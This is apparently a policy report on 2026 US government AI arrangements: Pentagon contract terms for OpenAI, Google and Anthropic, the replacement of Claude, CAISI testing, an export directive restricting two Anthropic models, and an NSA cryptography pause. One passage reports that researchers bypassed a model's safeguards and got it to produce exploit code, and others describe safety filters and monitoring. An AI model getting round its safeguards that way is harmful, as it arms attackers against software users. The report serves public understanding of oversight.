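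Tillipman argues that under OpenAI's wording, the government interprets the limits because it interprets the laws they refer to. Anthropic's term "mass surveillance" would also have needed interpreting, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance even where it was lawful, so the Pentagon could not have settled a dispute by showing that its conduct was legal.

OpenAI says the contract's limits would survive if Congress or the Pentagon later relaxed the rules, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman finds only limited support for this in the published excerpts. They cite one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but that date appears in the sentence on testing weapons systems, not in the one on human control.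 The legal analysis *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) goes further and argues that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the Pentagon uses the system. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rest of the contract.

Based on the published wording, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon more than OpenAI's. Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI normally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim a breach of its own agreement and, it says, terminate it, though only after the surveillance had happened.

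OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Carson doubted that the contract contained such a term, because it would keep the models out of intelligence work during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a genuine exclusion would be in the contract rather than in a tweet.

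### Control through the cloud

OpenAI relies more on technology than on the contract to enforce its red lines. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on equipment in the field. It claims "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring programs around a model. These include classifiers that check whether users are crossing the red lines. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work on the deployment.

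Anthropic had firm prohibitions but no technical means of enforcing them, whereas OpenAI's prohibitions largely follow the law, but the company may be able to block a forbidden use in real time. Washington Technology reports Tillipman's remark that it was ironic for the Pentagon to object to a private company constraining the military and then sign a deal that appears to give another company considerable operational control.

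OpenAI goes too far when it says that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model on the device itself. A drone with a working data link could in principle take its instructions from a distant server, though enemy jamming and delays make that a poor way to run a weapon.

OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but the published text does not settle which provision takes precedence if OpenAI's filters block a lawful use. The January memorandum favored models without usage constraints, which suggests the Pentagon would want the lawful use to be allowed. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Tillipman, and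 expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By Altman's account, OpenAI's control over its filters therefore depends on having better models than its rivals.

The amendment The Intercept obtained supports part of OpenAI's description. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. Engineers there could see much more of how the military uses a model than Anthropic could, but they would also be helping to run the operations they were supposed to monitor.

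The government completely blacked out a section of the same amendment called "System Oversight". The section might protect OpenAI's safety stack or give the military a way to override it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released on xAI and Google, but the government had not yet produced those companies' classified-network agreements, which could still contain one.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

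The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would refuse few requests. The Intercept received a version of amendment P00003 that called on OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

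The document appeared to be final because The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the records lawsuit then confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one.

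Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no date for sending it.

Both accounts are consistent with the February 6 signature, since the parties may have signed a P00003 without the phrase and an official may have released the wrong file. OpenAI and the Pentagon are best placed to know, and their denials are specific, but both have reasons to deny it and neither gave The Intercept the signed page. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

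Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean only that the model must help with military tasks that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses, such as prioritizing targets for a drone strike. Such a model could still refuse other requests, like designing a biological weapon. The released clause does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. If OpenAI's account is right, the company turned down a Pentagon term in private and kept its contract.

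### The eight companies of May 1

On the morning of May 1, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies. It added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense's updates, so some reports count seven companies and others eight. The final list in the War Department release is SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI. Reflection is a young AI company that Nvidia backs.

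Of the eight companies, OpenAI, xAI and Google already had agreements for classified work, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are important largely because they run the cloud services that models need. Few terms are public. The Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) described its own agreement as "for lawful use". In a July letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026), senators raised the concern that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it uses the tools.

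More is known about Google's terms because The Information reported on them. Google amended its existing contract in late April to allow "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the parties' agreement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, the last phrase could permit even mass surveillance if a person supervised it. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

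Google's deal requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, which makes the deal more permissive than OpenAI's (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, as published | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without human oversight |
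| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | None where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them without human oversight |
| Safety filters | Anthropic cannot change the model after delivery | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request |

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI. Two months later, Google either did not ask for the same control over its own filters or did not get it.

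### Protests by employees

Pressure from employees and users visibly affected OpenAI. Tillipman reports that hundreds of workers at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Scientific American also attributes the surveillance limits OpenAI added to internal and public pressure. It is hard to say how much the employees achieved by themselves, because OpenAI was losing customers to a rival in the same few days.

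Google's employees got nothing comparable. On April 27, more than 560 of them published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, and news of the deal broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, whereas after the earlier protest against Project Maven it had not sought more of that work.

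Part of the difference, according to Fortune (2026), is that Google could point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing might carry serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's punishment therefore weakened the employees' position as well as the company's, because anyone asking Google to refuse in April was asking it to risk the same treatment.

Google can still stay out of a particular project. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. A company that rejects a clause the Pentagon wants in every AI contract risks more, because it may lose all of those contracts.

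### GenAI.mil

Most military employees encounter these companies' models on unclassified systems. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its AI platform for everyday office work, in December 2025 and opened it to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By May 1, about 1.3 million people had used it, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. Those totals don't measure how many people kept using it after trying it once.

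For almost nine months, Google's Gemini was the only one of the four labs' models on the platform. Officials had said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. ChatGPT went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, both approved for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT's military version is for paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

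Users disagree about how good the platform is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that one official requires staff to run a document through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another official pays for Claude at home, where work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes. That official complained that they could not build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox, which suggests that access to agents is uneven, given the Pentagon's count. For this official, at least, the restrictions on what a model could do on government systems were a bigger obstacle than the choice of model.

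### How long it took to replace Claude

The clearest measure of the Pentagon's own dependence on Claude is how long it expected the replacement to take. When Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on February 27, he allowed six months for the handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start replacing the products then used in operations in Iran.

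| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth sets a six-month handover |
| June 15 | At least two-thirds of AI workflows moved |
| September 10 | About 90 percent moved, with the rest due by the end of the month |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The percentages are rough. The June figure was for AI workflows, while Michael was discussing classified systems in September. He introduced his number with "I'd say" and added that the military had finished moving Maven, the targeting platform, months earlier. The last tenth of the move went slowly. The Russian news site BFM.ru had already reported 90 percent on August 26.

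The Pentagon says it has now completed its move away from Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of the BBC's report, states that the Pentagon switched to other models for the intelligence analysis it had done with Claude. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same reporting, adds that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful. The Pentagon's confirmation is hard to reconcile with April's reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, unless the NSA has since stopped using it.

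Replacement therefore took a little over seven months, about a month longer than the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed. At that pace, Anthropic could not have counted on the Pentagon's dependence to protect it for long.

Anthropic also could not easily exploit the military's dependence on Claude while it lasted. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if the company had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. An ordinary customer would have had to negotiate. Anthropic never tested this, since it had offered to keep supplying the model during the transition.

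Michael has since said that, apart from the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". Vincent reports his reasoning that the lead in AI changes every month, so the military could have been stuck with a model that had fallen behind. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already announced in June that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

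With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily do without any one of them, so a single lab's refusal has less effect. Having several would help much less if the main labs refused the same term together. A contract with another lab also does not make its model ready to take over, because engineers still have to connect the model to each system and test it there. Michael says that Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than either, and that each model suits different missions. If units build their work around those differences, the Pentagon could come to depend on several companies at once, each for a job that the others do less well.

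## The June 2026 export order and early government access to new models

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, other officials were trying to get access to the labs' newest models before the public did. Early access can mean that an agency may examine a model before its release, use it before most others can, or stop the lab from releasing it. The earliest agreements only let agencies examine models.

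### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for risks to national security. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

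On May 5, 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its public release, and developers may supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. A model with all its safeguards might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and evaluators would then learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

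The agreements are voluntary, as the accounting firm EY notes. They provide for evaluation and research but not approval, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release, and CAISI's influence depends on giving a lab information it did not already have.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump made early access a wider policy in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role.

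The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a lab could ask whether a model in development counts as covered. The lab could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public could wait considerably longer than that for access.

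The order does not bind the labs, and it sets no penalty for a lab that declines to take part. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but this limits only how officials may read that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency could still block a model if it had a separate legal basis for doing so.

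The administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies raised concerns about innovation, EY reports. The final version cut the preview period from 90 days to 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm, called the change a "minor win" for the industry but said companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the order was a step in the right direction but worried that it lacked clear criteria for a covered model. Because the benchmark is classified, a lab may not know where the threshold lies unless officials share it.

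### The letter of June 12

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

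Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times.

The June 2026 export order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it needs a license for something the general rules may allow. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. It does not publish them, though broader public restrictions often follow.

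Export law also applies inside the United States, where sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would have needed a license before a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office could use Fable 5.

Anthropic therefore had to exclude foreigners living in the United States as well as users abroad, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. To be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

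### How serious the flaw was

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered this a minor lapse. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it first reviewed were simple and already known. When it repeated the work in the Amazon report with less capable models, they found the same vulnerabilities. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would not have kept this ability from them. Anthropic also said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

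Public reports summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the flaw as more serious. According to these reports, the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, but it at least named the models it used for comparison, while the administration did not comment on its reasons.

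The government's better argument is that someone might have found a broader bypass next. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, such a bypass could have given any user abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials who saw one bypass within days of the launch could reasonably fear others. But Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to bypasses. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, every frontier lab would have to stop releasing models.

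That argument also does little to explain the restrictions on Mythos 5, since vetted partners were already using it with fewer safeguards. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

### New ground in export law

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

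The letter also went beyond earlier practice in what it treated as an export. The Biden administration had written controls on model weights, which someone can copy and carry abroad. Lutnick's letter covered remote use, in which customers query a model over the internet while it stays on the provider's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it involved no transfer of technology or source code. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

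Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, while one of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Even a lab that expected to win in court would have had to keep its newest models off the market during the case, unless a judge quickly suspended the order. For a company that sells worldwide, this threat is much more serious than losing a Pentagon contract.

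### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations on a government-approved list, including those organizations' foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

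On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. "A license is no longer required", Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter to Anthropic seen by Reuters, he gave three commitments by the company as the reason (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day.

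| Subject | Commerce's letter, as reported | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Quickly investigate significant bypasses and misuse, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing |
| New models | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing |
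| Malicious activity | Report it to the government | Share threat intelligence reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created under the June 2 order |
| Research | No reported term | Set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a "significant compute allocation" |
| Other labs | No reported term | Work toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

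Anthropic did not promise to wait for permission before releasing a model. Commerce's term about protocols is vaguer and could be broader. Cybersecurity News describes it as covering "release protocols", which might include the timing of a launch.

Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic could therefore lose access to its foreign customers again even if it kept every commitment. Its cooperation remained voluntary under the June 2 order, but it now had reason to fear that stopping would bring the controls back.

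Some of these commitments predated the letter. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The clearest concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained it to block the behavior in the Amazon report, though it considered the problem minor. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding.

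### The government's own use of Mythos

Some agencies were eager to use Anthropic's models. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using an earlier version of Mythos in April, while the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation was in effect. Pentagon offices still had months to remove Anthropic's products, so the NSA was not necessarily breaking a rule, but adopting a new Anthropic model went against the purpose of the designation.

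The attraction was probably the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic claimed in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An agency that protects secret networks would want such a tool even while its parent department was fighting with the supplier. Anthropic also worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and White House offices that spring as the government developed the approach behind the June 2 order.

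Commerce partly lifted its restrictions on June 26 and allowed more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). For a few days, agencies could use Mythos 5 while Anthropic's ordinary customers could use neither model. Commerce also decided which private companies got this early access. Under the June 2 order, labs and officials were supposed to choose early users together, but after the June 12 letter Anthropic needed the government's approval for each one.

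Choosing who gets a powerful model first is a substantial power. It determines, for example, which banks can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before criminals have a comparable one.

### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26 OpenAI also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. After previewing the model to officials, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward broader release in the following weeks. According to Sobhan, Altman wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

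Just Security had noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI's experience counts against that explanation, although OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's. The order may well have made the request harder to refuse. Commerce had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models and could presumably have sent OpenAI a similar letter.

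Officials may have gone further in private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The article says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It names neither the models nor the legal power that officials used, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. If it is right, the government has been doing informally what section 3(c) of the June order did not authorize.

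### The cryptography request

By the end of 2026, officials were trying to influence research that might never become a product. In July, Anthropic was still publishing such work freely. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

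On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

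By then, news reports had said that the NSA had asked the labs to pause AI-powered cryptography research. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this work at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had largely stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but was unsure whether every lab had complied.

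The joint statement neither announced a pause nor denied one. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and strengthened safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They might have done much of this without any request, since publishing a way to attack the internet's encryption could help criminals before that encryption was replaced. But they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which they would have had little reason to include if they fully agreed with a pause.

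Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter measures. People in the AI industry might need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, labs might have to limit what commercial users could do, and the agency might see significant code-breaking results first. The government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended these as formal requirements or who would enforce them.

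On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It described its work with the labs as protection against foreign spies. The denial is broad, but it doesn't rule out a pause in one narrow field, because the agency could still believe that technology as a whole was not slowing down.

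Altman defended the government's role, calling encryption a "special case" and saying officials were right that they should determine "who sees what when". A short delay could give banks and browser makers time to adopt stronger encryption and reduce the chance that China steals an unfinished attack from a lab. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

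These arguments depend on how long the pause lasts. A few weeks to coordinate repairs could help defenders, but an indefinite pause would leave them unaware of weaknesses that others may find. A clearance requirement could also exclude the labs' foreign experts from the work.

### Early access by agreement or by law

The best reason for early access is the time it gives defenders. If officials see a powerful hacking model a month before others do, they can start protecting government networks, hospitals and utilities. The NSA also knows things about foreign attackers that a lab's own testers do not. And a lab can fix a problem before launch without taking a product away from people who rely on it. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI.

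However, early government testing did not give Anthropic an approval it could rely on. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as part of a program in which testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them, but the Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objects to the procedure and wants Congress to create one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large lab may also benefit from rules that bind its competitors, but Anthropic's complaint is sound, because the June 12 letter did not specify what the company had to fix. Just Security urged Commerce to explain publicly what the threat was, how to remove it and whether other models might face similar restrictions. If the criteria were public, other labs could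 correct the same flaw before receiving a letter, and a court could compare officials' reasons with the legal standard.

Congress could set the procedure in a statute and let an agency update the technical thresholds, because Congress moves slowly and a threshold written into law could be obsolete within months. The statute could specify who decides, how soon, what reasons the lab must receive and how it may appeal. The most sensitive tests could stay classified, since publishing every test could help a lab train its model to pass them. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker step, which is for Commerce to use an existing category of its export list to publish a control on models above stated technical limits. All the labs would then know roughly which models concerned the government, although doubts about Commerce's power over remote access would remain.

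A statute would also give the government a firmer power to block software than it has now, which is a drawback for anyone who distrusts official control over AI. That drawback has to be weighed against the powers officials already exercise through private letters and requests. Examining a model with a lab's consent requires little new law. The case for published criteria is much stronger when the government stops a release, because the company can lose customers and defenders can lose a useful tool.

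## Technology executives as Army reserve officers and defense advisers

On June 13, 2025, a month before the Pentagon announced its agreements with the four AI labs, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They formed Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, a unit of part-time advisers who keep their civilian careers. The Army's stated aim was to "fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation" (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). Three more members joined on June 10, 2026.

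| Officer | Joined | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly OpenAI's chief research officer |
| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare |
| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures |
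| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research and former Reddit vice president; the Army named no current employer |

Weil was the only serving executive from the four labs with Pentagon agreements. By the following summer, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) described him as OpenAI's former chief product officer.

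The defense secretary's office had suggested such a unit to the armed services about 18 months before the launch, and the Army volunteered to try it. The Army did not hold an open competition for the first four places. Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually* (2025) quotes a Wired story saying that Sankar helped recruit the other three. The Army has since invited public applications and cut the time needed to bring in a specialist officer from more than 18 months to about six months.

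### Terms of service

In June 2025, Army spokesman Steve Warren said the executives would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year, like any other reservist. That comes to about 38 days. Baker (2026) reports in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* that members must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and can work remotely.

Most officers need more than a decade to reach lieutenant colonel. The military also lets doctors, chaplains and veterinarians start above the lowest officer rank, but accounts differ on whether the executives receive similar training. Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) describes a four-week course at Fort Benning, Georgia, a fitness test, and the Army's height and weight standards. According to Baker, the other specialists go through their own version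 of boot camp, but Detachment 201 does not.

The chain of command is also unclear. The first four members joined as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists who do not report to a unit on a local post. An Army official told Defense One that members would work out individually how to spend their days and how the Army would supervise them. In its 2026 announcement, the Army describes them as advisers to senior leaders but does not name a commander.

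The Army could have hired the technology executives as civilian consultants. Alex Miller, its chief technology officer, said it put them in uniform because they wanted to serve that way and because soldiers respond differently to someone who wears one. He also pointed out that the Army can deploy them.

### What the officers have done

The Army commissioned the first four executives before deciding which projects they would work on. Warren said they would first learn the basics of being an officer, including "which hand to salute with". When asked about their projects in July 2025, another official replied, "There isn't an answer yet." A third spokesman, Dave Butler, had suggested they would work on broad subjects such as recruiting and training technical talent, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025).

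A year later the Army credited them with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the military's own factories and depots, strategies for autonomous systems, and defenses against drones. A spokesman repeated this list when a reporter asked for more detail. In a January 2026 interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Miller said the officers had helped the Army send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, look for ways to produce critical munitions more quickly, and apply lessons from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. Sankar had mainly helped with talent management.

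All of this comes from the Army, which has an interest in showing that its experiment worked. "Influenced" could mean one helpful meeting or months of work. Miller's account at least names a unit a reporter could question, but no independent account has established what any of the officers changed. Baker still found their daily duties unclear in June 2026. A spokesman told her that the officers hold brainstorming sessions with senior leaders and advise Army teams directly on "technical system changes", which is closer to engineering than the broad subjects Butler had described.

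### The conflict-of-interest rules

Federal law lets part-time officials keep outside jobs but limits what they may work on. The rules depend partly on whether someone is a "special Government employee". The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 202* defines this generally as a person appointed to temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. A reserve officer also qualifies while on active duty solely for training.

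An officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty is treated as an ordinary officer under these laws. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird, 29 F.3d 647 (D.C. Cir. 1994)* (1994) explains that a federal appeals court applied the 130-day limit to a reservist. Detachment 201's members are far below that limit on either account of their hours.

Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to accept a private salary for their government work, but it exempts special Government employees. A company can therefore keep paying an executive who has that status during two weeks of reserve duty.

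The main restriction is Title 18, Section 208 of the U.S. Code, which also covers special Government employees. It makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract or other "particular matter" in which the official knows that he or she, a spouse, a minor child or an employer has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an officer could commit an offense by recommending his own company's product, even if, as Warren told reporters, the executives were "not making acquisition decisions".

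Officials can waive the ban in writing, for example when they judge an interest too small to affect someone's work. The Army granted no such waivers in 2025, according to its answers to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *2025 Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. Regulations separately exempt some very minor interests.

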